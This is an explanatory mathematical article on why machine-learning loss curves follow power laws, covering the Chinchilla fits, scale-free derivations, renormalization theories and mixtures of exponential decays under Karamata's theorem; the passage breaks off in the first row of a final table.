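# Why Power Laws Recur in Machine Learning Scaling

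## Power laws in machine learning and why they are puzzling

A power law is a relation of the form y = A x^(-b), in which multiplying x by a fixed factor always divides y by another fixed factor. A neural network's error often follows a power law as engineers enlarge the network, give it more data or train it for longer, and researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. They can use it to forecast the result of an expensive training run from a handful of cheap ones. The pattern is puzzling because the separate facts and skills that make up a model's ability mostly improve differently, either exponentially fast or in a jump.

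### Loss and the scaling formulas

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss, or average prediction error. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A token given probability 1/2 contributes 0.69 to this average, and one given probability 1/100 contributes 4.6. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by loss or, equivalently, by perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from raw text.

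No model can bring the loss to zero, since text is not fully predictable: many words could follow "she opened the". The floor that remains with unlimited resources is the irreducible loss, E. Everything above the floor is reducible loss, and the power law describes only that part. The two standard formulas are

L(N) = E + A N^(-a)

L(D) = E + B D^(-b)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. Each formula varies one resource and holds the other fixed. The fitted floor then depends on the fixed resource, as Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out. If data are scarce, ever larger models level off well above the true unpredictability of text.

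The history is short. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured error against data and model size across a broad range of applications. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then found power laws for language models in size, data and computing power, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split of a computing budget between size and data, and fitted both at once:

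L(N, D) = E + A N^(-a) + B D^(-b)

E is the entropy of natural text, the second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. Their fit gave E = 1.69, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later showed that the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 data points from a published graph and obtained E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With the corrected fit, the data penalty is about 0.46 at ten billion tokens and 0.20 at a hundred billion.

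"Law" is a strong word for such a formula, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats as an empirical regularity that holds within a family of comparable runs, with the same kind of model, data mixture and training method. The formula relates loss to resources and doesn't predict how fast loss will fall over time, because developers change their methods as well as their budgets. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

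### Exponential and power-law decay

An exponential decay, exp(-rt), halves every ln 2 / r units of time, whatever its current value. This half-life is a characteristic scale of the curve, a fixed length of time set by r.

A power law t^(-b) halves each time t is multiplied by 2^(1/b), not each time t increases by a fixed amount, so it has no half-life. With b = 1/3, which is close to the corrected exponents above, the factor is 2^3 = 8. A developer who has trained on one billion tokens needs a total of eight billion to halve the reducible loss, 64 billion to halve it again, and 512 billion to halve it a third time.

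The table compares an exponential and a power law that start at the same value and are equal again at eight units of training. The exponential halves with every seven additional units, while the power law halves each time training increases eightfold.

| Units of training | Exponential: loss remaining | Power law, b = 1/3: loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 25% | 41% |
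| 22 | 12.5% | 36% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 512 | about 10^(-20)% | 12.5% |

The first two rows are not enough to tell the curves apart. By 64 units, the exponential's loss is almost gone, while a quarter of the power law's loss remains. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always removes the same share of the remaining loss, so progress never speeds up or stops. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports a fitted exponent of about 0.32 for language models predicting words from a checklist of early vocabulary, so each doubling of the training text removed about a fifth of the remaining reducible loss.

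### Reading a log-log plot

Researchers usually draw scaling laws on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications in both directions. Subtracting the floor from L(D) and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log B − b log D

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. A steeper line means faster improvement. An exponential on the same axes bends downwards ever more steeply, and it is straight only if the horizontal axis is linear rather than logarithmic.

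The straight line on a log-log plot can make the returns to scaling look better than they are. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) observes that, in the best-known graph by Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much computing power. This follows from the exponent for computing power, which was 0.050, because 2^(1/0.050) is 2^20, or roughly a million. The exponents for model size and data were 0.076 and 0.095, so doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by only about 5%.

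These exponents look far smaller than those of Hoffmann and Besiroglu, partly because Kaplan's formulas had no floor and so described the total loss. When model size is not a constraint, the corrected Chinchilla fit puts the total loss at about 2.41 for five billion tokens and 2.07 for fifty billion. A power law through those two points has an exponent of only 0.065, although the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.37. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can easily shrink an estimated exponent to less than half its value.

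### Training time and data in a single pass

At each training step, a model processes a batch of text and adjusts its parameters slightly. If it trains on each token only once, the amount of data used is the batch size multiplied by the number of steps, so with a fixed batch size, data is proportional to training time. A power law in one is then a power law in the other, with the same exponent, and an exponential in time is likewise an exponential in data. A theory about the speed of learning can therefore also serve as a theory about dataset size.

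Developers of large language models usually train in a single pass over the data, or close to it. The computing power C used in training is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, about six for each of the N parameters on each of the D tokens.

The equivalence between training time and data no longer holds once a model reads its data repeatedly, because training time can grow while the data stay the same. The information in the dataset may then become the bottleneck. Even in one pass, a checkpoint taken halfway through a long run is not quite the same as the final model from a shorter run. Developers shrink the adjustments to the model towards the end of training, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that checkpoints taken before this reduction have a higher loss than models whose schedule was planned for that amount of data.

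### Fast parts, slow whole

If a model attempts one problem repeatedly, with the same chance p of success each time, the probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. If p is 0.1, the chance that every attempt fails is 35% after ten attempts and 0.5% after fifty. When a model learns a single fact, its error can also shrink exponentially. This happens if every training step closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the model's answer and the right one.

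Models learn other abilities abruptly. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whose loss dropped sharply when it learned to copy facts from earlier in its input, though its ability to recognise identity elements improved steadily. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens of ordinary text. The loss on a given token typically stayed flat, fell steeply during a short stretch of training, then levelled off. In the same runs, the average loss over all tokens followed a power law.

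An exponential has a characteristic time, its half-life, and a jump has the moment at which it happens. The average loss shows no such time across many orders of magnitude. Averaging alone does not explain the difference, since a thousand identical exponentials average to the same exponential, and a thousand simultaneous jumps average to one jump. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that a theory should explain both the predictable decline of the mean loss and the sudden appearance of particular abilities.

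Wang and colleagues distinguish three possible origins of the power law. It could come from the training process as a whole, for instance from its schedule or its noise. Each token's loss could fall as a power law, in which case there would be no mismatch between the single-token curves and the average to explain. Or the model could learn different tokens at different times, so that the average loss reflects the spread of learning times. Their single-token curves are evidence against a power law in each token, and noise is an unlikely source because those curves agree closely between runs with different random seeds. The remaining possibility is related to an old mathematical fact, that exponentials with sufficiently varied rates can add up to a power law.

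The size of the exponent also needs explaining. According to Hestness and colleagues, most earlier theoretical work derived exponents of 1/2 or 1. The fits for language models give about 1/3, so these models learn more slowly than the classical arguments suggest.

Some of the abruptness may be an illusion. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) notes the view that sudden abilities are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the chance of getting each one right rises smoothly from 50% to 90%. The success rate on the whole task then jumps from 0.1% to 35%. This objection applies well to benchmark scores but less well to the work of Wang and colleagues, who measured the loss itself, a continuous quantity, and still found steps.

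Real text is messier than the puzzle implies, which is a better reason for caution. Michaud and colleagues inspected many tokens across models of different sizes and found that the loss dropped at one particular size on some tokens but improved at several sizes on most. They suggest that predicting a token of the second kind draws on several skills, which the model acquires at different scales. If so, the sharp transitions occur in individual skills, and the loss on a single token already averages over a few of them.

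### Zipf's law

Differences between the things a model learns can produce a power law only if they follow a suitable pattern. One candidate is the pattern in word counts described by Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. According to the law, when the words of a long text are ranked from most to least common, the word at rank i occurs about 1/i times as often as the word at rank 1. If the most common word occurs 60,000 times, the second occurs about 30,000 times, the tenth about 6,000 times and the ten-thousandth about 6 times.

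In an idealised text with exactly these counts and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the ten most common words make up 30% of the running text. The 9,000 words beyond rank 1,000 are each rare, but together they make up 24%. A learner sees the most common word about once in every ten words, but the ten-thousandth only about once in every hundred thousand.

Theories of scaling use a slightly more general pattern, a Zipf-like distribution, in which the frequency of the item at rank i is proportional to i^(-(1+α)) for some α above zero. The extra α keeps the sum of the frequencies finite over an infinite list, whereas the sum of 1/i grows without limit. Michaud and colleagues apply the pattern to skills, which are harder to count than words.

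The evidence on whether frequencies of this kind cause the scaling laws varies in strength. A derivation can prove that a given distribution of skills or learning rates leads to a power law, but not that real data have that distribution. Experimenters can set the frequencies in artificial data and check whether the exponent responds as predicted. Measurements on trained models and on text test whether the assumed ingredients exist outside artificial data. Curve fitting establishes the shape of the loss curve but gives little evidence about its cause. For example, Barkeshli and colleagues found that the loss still fell as a power law when they trained transformers on random walks through a network of points, data with no power law in them.

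## Derivation from the absence of a characteristic scale

A short algebraic proof shows that a continuous curve with no characteristic scale must be a power law. This is the most general explanation of the power law. The proof uses no facts about neural networks, so it applies to any learner but doesn't explain how a particular learner works.

### The scaling condition and its solution

Let L(x) be the reducible loss after x units of some resource, such as training tokens. The curve is scale-free if multiplying x by any constant c multiplies the loss by a number g(c) that depends on c alone:

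L(cx) = g(c) L(x) for every c > 0

For example, if doubling the data removes a fifth of the reducible loss at a million tokens, it must also remove a fifth at a trillion. The following proof assumes that L is positive and continuous.

1. Setting x = 1 gives g(c) = L(c)/L(1), so the curve itself determines g.
2. Write f(x) = L(x)/L(1). Dividing the condition by L(1) turns it into f(cx) = f(c) f(x).
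3. Logarithms turn the products into sums. With h(u) = ln f(e^u), the equation becomes h(u + v) = h(u) + h(v).
4. Applying this repeatedly gives h(m/n) = (m/n) h(1) for every fraction m/n. The values of h at all fractions therefore lie on one straight line through zero and, because h is continuous, so do the values in between. Call the slope of the line −b.
5. Undoing the logarithm gives f(x) = x^(-b), and hence L(x) = A x^(-b), with A = L(1) and g(c) = c^(-b).

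*Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) identifies the equation in step 2 as the multiplicative version of Cauchy's functional equation. If we don't assume continuity, the equation also has other solutions, but they are too irregular to draw.

Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, reaches the same result by calculus. Differentiating the condition with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives x L'(x) = −b L(x), where b = −L'(1)/L(1). (The printed solution has this fraction upside down, which does not affect the conclusion.) A 1% increase in x therefore always lowers the loss by about b%, so a single comparison, such as the loss before and after doubling the data, is enough to find the exponent.

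An exponential L(x) = exp(-rx) fails the condition because the ratio L(2x)/L(x) is exp(-rx), which depends on x. With a half-life of one unit, going from one unit to two halves the loss, but going from ten to twenty divides it by 1,024, so there is no single number g(2). An exponential instead satisfies L(x + s) = exp(-rs) L(x), which means that adding a fixed amount to x multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Sornette (1998), in *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions*, points out that multiplying x by a constant is the same as shifting log x, so a power law has in log x the symmetry that an exponential has in x. The rate r changes if an engineer counts tokens in thousands, but the exponent b does not, because it has no units.

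Real curves may satisfy the condition only approximately, with a closer match at large x. Mathematicians call a function L regularly varying if L(cx)/L(x) approaches c^(-b) as x grows. Such a function is x^(-b) times a slowly varying factor, such as ln x. Between one billion and ten billion tokens, a factor of ln x grows by only 11%, which has the same effect over that range as lowering b by about 0.05. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) explains that the power law holds only asymptotically for these functions.

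### Ripples from a single scaling factor

The words "for every c" are essential to the proof. If the condition holds only for one factor c and its powers, the general solution is

L(x) = x^(-b) P(ln x / ln c)

where P is any positive function that repeats with period 1. Multiplying x by c adds 1 to the argument of P and leaves P unchanged. On log-log axes, the curve is a straight line with evenly spaced ripples.

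Sornette illustrates this with the Cantor set, formed by removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. Magnifying the set by a factor of three reproduces it exactly, with twice as many visible pieces, but magnifying it by 1.5 does not. The number of pieces grows on average as the magnification to the power log 2/log 3, or about 0.63, though it rises in jumps at the powers of three. In the algebra, these jumps correspond to complex exponents. Since e^(2πin) = 1 for any whole number n, the equation for the single factor c still holds when 2πin/ln c is added to the exponent.

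A researcher who trained models only at successive triplings of the data would miss a ripple with c = 3, because every measurement would fall at the same point of the cycle. Testing a second factor solves the problem. A continuous curve that satisfies the condition for both doubling and tripling has no ripples, since no number of doublings equals a number of triplings.

Ripples can also be too small to notice. Suppose skills come in tiers, each ten times rarer than the one before, and the error on each skill decays exponentially at a rate proportional to the skill's frequency. If the tiers' shares of the error give a decay exponent of 1/3, the total error ripples only about 2% above and below the straight line. A loss curve can therefore look scale-free even when the skills behind it have a strongly preferred ratio between their frequencies.

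### What the argument does not determine

The proof gives the form of the curve but not the value of b. Two recent proposals, both compatible with L(x) = A x^(-b), differ on what determines b. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, while changes to the architecture or data alter only the coefficients. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) suggests instead that a broad class of architectures shares exponents that depend on the dataset.

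The proof also does not explain why a scale is missing, which is a question about the data or the training process, or establish the range over which the power law holds. That range cannot be infinite, because A x^(-b) grows without limit as x approaches zero, while a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8. *Tropical Cyclones as a Critical Phenomenon* (2011) describes the equivalent problem for probabilities: a power-law density over all positive numbers has an infinite total, so it needs a cut-off at one end. For processes in time, *On the transformation of the Maxwell-Boltzmann Distribution to a Power-Law* (2026) notes that the starting values also set scales. The process can become scale-free only once it has moved far from its start.

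A further limit is that the proof covers functions of one variable. The loss of a language model depends on both the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D, and it can be scale-free in the sense that suitable increases in both multiply the reducible loss by a constant. The general form is then

L(N, D) = N^(-a) F(D / N^(a/b))

where F is any function. The reducible part of the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues is one example, with F(z) = A + B z^(-b), but the absence of a scale does not single it out.

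Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a regularity of this type within training runs. The loss curves for models of different sizes matched almost exactly when they divided the time in each run by the run's total length and the reducible loss by its final value. *Universal scaling law* (2026) adds that this happens at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and with suitable training settings. The shared curve need not be a power law, because each run's length gives it a characteristic scale.

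### How a characteristic scale returns

Qiu and colleagues got the best collapse when they subtracted their estimate of the irreducible loss. On CIFAR-5M, an image dataset, subtracting a very different number destroyed the collapse. This is because the irreducible loss introduces a scale. In the formula L = E + B D^(-b), the irreducible loss E equals the data penalty B D^(-b) when D = (B/E)^(1/b). With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, and no limit from model size, this is a little over 200 million tokens. At that point the slope of the total loss on log-log axes has magnitude b/2, and it keeps getting shallower as the data grow. The total loss is therefore not scale-free, although the reducible loss is.

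A finite number of skills has the opposite effect and makes the curve steeper at the end. In the idealised Zipf text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the rarest word appears about once in every hundred thousand words. After a million words of text, the chance that a learner has not encountered it is only about e^(-10), or 0.005%. With no rarer words left to learn, the remaining error decays exponentially, with a characteristic scale of a hundred thousand words.

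A finite model also sets a scale. With N fixed, extra data help until the data penalty falls below the penalty for model size, and this crossover occurs at a larger dataset size as N grows. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, analyse a related limit in the data. In their model, latent (hidden) variables with a power-law spectrum generate the data, and the scaling law breaks down when there are fewer latent variables than either training examples or features in the model.

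### Zhang's conditions for a scale-free training process

Some theorists have used renormalization, a method from physics, to look for the absence of a scale in the training process itself. Renormalizing a system means removing its finest details and then rescaling what is left to the original size. A system that this procedure leaves unchanged is at a fixed point, where its measurable quantities follow power laws. Newman writes that these fixed points first motivated physicists to study power laws, although most power laws observed in experiments probably have other causes.

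Zhang (2025), in *When Does Learning Renormalize?*, considers gradient flow, an idealisation of training with infinitely small steps. For squared error, the remaining errors e obey de/dt = −M(t) e, where M is a matrix built from the network's gradients. Each eigenvalue λ of M is the rate at which one component of the error decays, and the eigenvalues shift as the network changes its internal features. Zhang sorts the components into bands of equal width in log λ and studies the speed v(λ, t) at which error drifts along the λ axis. The theorem has four main conditions:

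- Locality: the gradients in one block of the network change in a way that depends only on nearby blocks.
- Weak initial correlation: before training, the gradients of distant blocks are almost unrelated.
- Stability: the gradients stay bounded, and the eigenvalues never reorganise abruptly.
- Log-shift invariance: the influence of one band on another depends on the ratio of their eigenvalues and not on their absolute size.

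Log-shift invariance implies that log λ drifts at the same speed in every band, so v = λ c(t) for some function c. To find c, Zhang uses the time-rescaling covariance of gradient flow. Multiplying the loss by a constant a makes training run a times as fast and multiplies every eigenvalue by a, which leads to v(aλ, t/a) = a² v(λ, t). Substituting v = λ c(t) gives c(t/a) = a c(t). The only solution is c(t) = c0/t, where c0 is a constant, and therefore

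v(λ, t) = c0 λ/t

An eigenvalue that moves at this speed changes as t^(c0). To get a power law for the loss, Zhang also assumes, in a companion paper, *Renormalizable Spectral-Shell Dynamics as the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* (2025), that the initial error is spread over the eigenvalues as λ^(-s). The loss then falls with exponent b = (1 + c0)(1 − s). If s = 0.75, b is 0.25 when the features stay fixed (c0 = 0) and 0.375 when c0 = 0.5. The theory does not supply values for c0 or s.

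The derivation depends mostly on log-shift invariance, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Zhang describes it as "the absence of any intrinsic absolute scale" in the interactions between bands, and treats it as an idealisation rather than something to verify from the details of a network. The covariance step implicitly makes a similar assumption. Multiplying the loss by a relates two different training runs, and the equation for v follows only if the same function v describes both. This excludes any influence from the eigenvalues at the start of training, since an initial eigenvalue λ0 would provide a characteristic time, 1/λ0.

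Zhang gives a reason why log-shift invariance might hold in residual networks, where each layer adds a small correction to its input. Together, the layers change log λ by a sum of many small random steps, which gradually removes any trace of a particular scale. The proof requires a depth proportional to 1/(ε²η²), where ε is the size of each correction and η is the permitted error. With both equal to 0.1, that is 10,000 layers times an unspecified constant, whereas large language models have around a hundred. The proof also assumes that the corrections are random and have no preferred direction, which is doubtful after training. Zhang reports no experiments.

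### Renormalization for data with a power-law spectrum

In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) attribute the scale-freeness to the data and calculate the learning curve from it. They study very wide networks trained with squared error, weight decay and added noise. They split the target, which is the function the network must learn, into components called modes, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two power laws are inputs to the theory. The eigenvalue λ_k, which measures how easily the network learns mode k, is proportional to k^(-(1+α)), and the squared size of the target in that mode is proportional to k^(-(1+β)).

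With P training examples and noise level κ, an infinitely wide network learns a fraction λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P) of mode k. It therefore learns most of each mode up to about

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

and little of the modes beyond. The unlearned modes add up to an error proportional to k_P^(-β), which falls as P^(-β/(1+α)). Random variation in the trained network's output adds an error that falls as P^(-α/(1+α)). In their simulations α was 0.2 and β was 0.3, so the two exponents are 0.25 and 0.17, and the random variation dominates for large datasets.

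The renormalization procedure removes the modes that are hardest to learn and renumbers the rest. Because the spectrum is a power law, renumbering only multiplies it by a constant. This is the condition L(cx) = g(c) L(x), applied to the data's spectrum instead of the loss. The fixed point is the infinitely wide network. A finite width, or a small change to the loss function, makes the modes interact, but the corrections fall faster than the main terms, with exponents between 0.33 and 0.5 in the same example. Two networks that behave differently on small datasets should therefore behave alike on large ones.

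This convergence can be slow. The simple formula for the infinitely wide network matched the full calculation once there were about a thousand examples, while the interacting network's formula needed about a million. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also predicted how to adjust the noise level and interaction strength so that a network trained on 500 examples would make the same errors, mode by mode, as one trained on 1,000, and their simulations agreed. The tests used synthetic data and strong regularization. Training error and test error are identical in this approximation, so the theory cannot describe overfitting.

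Renormalization does not always lead to a scaling law. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to add numbers modulo 97 and studied grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after a network has memorised its training examples. They arranged the neurons so that strongly coupled ones were close together, merged neighbours in pairs and calculated how the couplings changed. The exponents they derived agreed with direct measurements to within 1–10%. These exponents describe behaviour near a transition at a characteristic time, about 145 passes through the data.

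### Is the argument circular?

One objection is that the argument restates the observation. A continuous curve is scale-free if and only if it is a power law, so saying that the loss has no characteristic scale is the same as saying that it follows a power law. Zhang's companion paper is an example of this circularity. It starts from the straight lines that researchers see on log-log plots, requires the theory to preserve them, and selects the velocity v = c0 λ/t on that basis, so this choice of velocity cannot explain why the lines are straight.

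The objection holds against the functional equation alone, but it has less force against Peraza Coppola and colleagues, who assume a scale-free spectrum and derive the loss exponent from it. Researchers can measure the spectrum separately, and the theory would be wrong if the loss exponent it predicts from that measurement did not match the observed one.

The equivalence explains why such different systems produce the same curve. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, shows that two mechanisms proposed for neural scaling laws, one based on frequencies and one on spectra, had already appeared in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work. He concludes that the learner's internal structure cannot be inferred from an observed learning curve, because different mechanisms produce curves of indistinguishable shape. Sornette makes the same point about earthquakes,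 whose energies follow a power law that many different models reproduce.

Sornette's remedy is to look for departures from the power law, and this is also the best defence of the scale-free argument. If a curve without a scale must be a power law, then a bend or ripple is evidence of a scale, and its position or spacing gives the scale's approximate size. Identifying the cause takes an experiment, such as enlarging the model when a loss curve flattens. If the plateau drops, model size was at least part of the limit, and if it does not, the cause is more likely to be the data or the irreducible loss. In the model of Maloney, Roberts and Sully, doubling the number of latent variables should double the number of training examples at which the scaling law breaks down.

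## Derivation from a mixture of exponential decays

A single exponential has a half-life, but a sum of exponentials with very different half-lives need not have one. Suppose the reducible loss is made up of many components, such as separate facts, and component i starts with weight w_i and decays at rate r_i. After a training time t, the loss is

L(t) = w_1 exp(-r_1 t) + w_2 exp(-r_2 t) + ...

An integral covers the case of infinitely many components:

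L(t) = ∫ exp(-rt) dU(r)

Here U(r) is the rate distribution, the total weight of all components with rates at most r. U rises from zero to L(0), the loss at the start of training, and L is the Laplace transform of U. A component with rate zero would never decay, so it belongs to the irreducible loss rather than to U.

### The components that remain at time t

By time t, a component with rate 1/t has fallen to e^(-1), or 37%, of its initial weight. One that decays ten times faster has fallen to 0.005%, and one that decays ten times more slowly still has 90%. Roughly, the components with rates above 1/t are gone and the rest are untouched, so L(t) is close to U(1/t), the total initial weight of the components with rates up to 1/t. Topollai and Choromanska (2026) use this picture in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* to explain why spreading a model's error over many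 components gives a power law. If U(r) = C r^b for small r, the loss is about C t^(-b) for large t.

The approximation becomes exact if each component disappears all at once at time 1/r instead of decaying exponentially. The argument therefore also covers abilities that a model acquires suddenly. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) approximates learning with a sharp cutoff like this, treating features up to a moving boundary as learned and later ones as unlearned. The cutoff works only in the middle of training, when the boundary is far from both the first feature and the last.

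For exponentials, integration by parts gives an exact formula:

L(t) = ∫ exp(-u) U(u/t) du, with u running from 0 to infinity

The loss is thus a weighted average of U over rates around 1/t. Substituting U(r) = C r^b into the formula gives L(t) = C Γ(1+b) t^(-b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For b between 0 and 1, Γ(1+b) lies between 0.885 and 1, so the rough estimate U(1/t) overestimates the loss by at most 13%.

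The exponent b is smaller when slow components carry more of the weight. If the weight is spread evenly over all rates from zero to some maximum, U(r) is proportional to r and b is 1. The components at least a thousand times slower than the fastest hold 0.1% of the weight. With b = 1/3, close to the exponents for language models, they hold 10%, a hundred times as much.

### Gamma-distributed rates

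One family of rate distributions gives a simple formula for the loss at all times. The gamma distribution with shape b and scale s has the density

r^(b-1) exp(-r/s) / (Γ(b) s^b)

and its mean is bs. Multiplying the density by exp(-rt) changes the exponential factor to exp(-r(t + 1/s)). The substitution u = r(t + 1/s) then turns the integral over r into Γ(b) (t + 1/s)^(-b), and the constants cancel to leave

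L(t) = (1 + st)^(-b)

For times much longer than 1/s, the mixture follows the power law (st)^(-b). With b = 1/3 and s = 3, the mean decay rate is 1. A single exponential with that rate falls to 37% of its initial value at t = 1 and to 0.005% at t = 10. The mixture falls to 63% at t = 1, 32% at t = 10 and 7% at t = 1,000.

The mixture's decay slows because the fast components disappear first. At time t, the remaining weight still has a gamma distribution with shape b, but its scale has shrunk from s to s/(1 + st). Its mean rate, bs/(1 + st), is also the proportional rate at which the loss is falling. When t is much larger than 1/s, this rate is about b/t, which does not depend on s.

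Schaeffer, in *Power Laws*, gives the version without a starting scale:

t^(-b) = (1/Γ(b)) ∫ r^(b-1) exp(-rt) dr

A pure power law is therefore also a mixture of exponentials, but with infinite total weight. This is consistent with t^(-b) growing without limit as t approaches zero.

### Karamata's theorem

The gamma distribution is a special case, but only its behaviour near r = 0 affects the exponent. Karamata's theorem, named after the mathematician Jovan Karamata, makes this precise. It requires that no component has a negative weight, so that U never decreases, and that the integral for L(t) is finite for every t > 0. Then, for any b > 0 and A > 0,

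L(t) ~ A t^(-b) as t → ∞

if and only if

U(r) ~ A r^b / Γ(1+b) as r → 0

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The theorem also allows a slowly varying factor ℓ, such as a logarithm. In that case L(t) ~ A t^(-b) ℓ(t) if and only if U(r) ~ A r^b ℓ(1/r) / Γ(1+b). For example, if U(r) ~ r^b ln(1/r) as r → 0, then L(t) ~ Γ(1+b) t^(-b) ln t as t → ∞. Textbooks such as *Scale Invariance, Power Laws, and Regular Variation* usually state the theorem for U at infinity and its transform near zero, but the proof also works with zero and infinity exchanged.

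With b = 0, the theorem covers losses that fall more slowly than any power law. Livi (2026) works out such a case in *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning*, where U(r) behaves as 1/ln(1/r), so the transform decays as 1/ln t. Each halving of the transform requires squaring t, so two halvings take t from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion.

The two directions of the theorem differ in difficulty. Bingham (2007), in *Tauberian Theorems and Large Deviations*, explains that passing from an object to a smoothed version of it is usually easy, and mathematicians call such a result Abelian. Here the loss is the smoothed version of U. Dividing the exact formula for L(t) by U(1/t) gives

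L(t) / U(1/t) = ∫ exp(-u) [U(u/t) / U(1/t)] du

If U follows a power law near zero, the ratio in square brackets approaches u^b, and the integral approaches Γ(1+b).

The reverse inference, from the loss to the rates, is Tauberian, and it fails without an extra condition because smoothing can hide irregularities. For example, if U(r) = r² [1 + sin(1/r)], then U(r)/r² keeps swinging between 0 and 2 as r approaches zero. The swings are so rapid that they almost cancel in the integral, and L(t) is 2/t² plus a term that shrinks faster than any power of 1/t. The loss therefore follows a power law although U does not. U sometimes decreases here, so some weights are negative, which Karamata's theorem does not allow.

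Godfrey Hardy and John Littlewood proved the hard direction in 1914. *A continuity theorem for generalised signed measures* (Herdegen, Liang and Shelley, 2022) describes their calculations as lengthy. Karamata found a much shorter proof in 1930.

### A sketch of the proof

Karamata's proof replaces a sharp cutoff with polynomials. Suppose L(t) ~ A t^(-b).

1. For any whole number k, the integral of (exp(-rt))^k over the rate distribution is L(kt). At late times this is close to k^(-b) L(t), so the assumption determines the integral of every power of exp(-rt).
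2. Adding up such powers gives the integral of P(exp(-rt)) for any polynomial P without a constant term. Divided by L(t), it approaches the value it would have if U were exactly proportional to r^b.
3. U(1/t) is the integral of a step function that equals 1 when exp(-rt) is at least 1/e and 0 otherwise. By Weierstrass's approximation theorem, there are polynomials just above and just below this step whose integrals are as close together as required.
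4. Because no weight is negative, U(1/t) lies between the integrals of the two polynomials. Squeezing them together shows that U(1/t)/L(t) approaches 1/Γ(1+b).

Step 4 would fail with negative weights, since a larger function could then have a smaller integral. *Secular Coefficients and the Holomorphic Multiplicative Chaos* (2020) uses the same squeeze argument for power series with random coefficients.

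Herdegen and colleagues use a different method, closer to the scaling argument for a single curve. They magnify the rate axis by a factor that grows with t and divide the weights by L(t). The transforms of the magnified distributions converge to λ^(-b), where λ is time measured in units of t. Only a pure power-law distribution of rates has that transform, so the magnified distributions must converge to it. The method also allows some negative weights, provided that positive and negative components don't nearly cancel in the transform and that the net weight in a narrow band of magnified rates is small.

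### From the rate distribution to a density

Many theories describe rates by a density u(r), the weight per unit of rate, instead of the running total U(r). Deriving the loss from the density requires no further condition. Topollai and Choromanska use the rule that a density of c r^(b-1) near zero gives a loss of c Γ(b) t^(-b).

The reverse step can fail even when all weights are positive. The density u(r) = 1 + cos(1/r) keeps oscillating between 0 and 2 as r approaches zero, yet U(r) ~ r and L(t) ~ 1/t. A mixture with finitely many components has no density, because all its weight sits at separate points.

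It is enough for the density u to be monotone near zero, meaning that it only rises or only falls as r decreases. The monotone density theorem then gives u(r) ~ b U(r)/r. To see why, suppose u falls as r increases. Between r and a slightly larger rate cr, the density is highest at r, so the weight in that interval is at most (c − 1) r u(r). That weight is also about (c^b − 1) U(r), so r u(r)/U(r) is at least about (c^b − 1)/(c − 1), which approaches b as c approaches 1. The same comparison just below r gives the upper bound.

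### Six exponentials that imitate a power law

Karamata's theorem describes the limit of infinite time, but a sum of a few exponentials can approximate a power law over a wide range of finite times. For example, suppose six components have rates 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, each weighted by the square root of its rate. Their sum should decay roughly as C t^(-1/2). Because the rates are evenly spaced in ln r, with a gap of ln 10, the expected value of C is Γ(1/2)/ln 10, or about 0.77.

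| Time t | Sum of six exponentials | 0.77 t^(-1/2) | Slowest component's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.770 | 0.4% |
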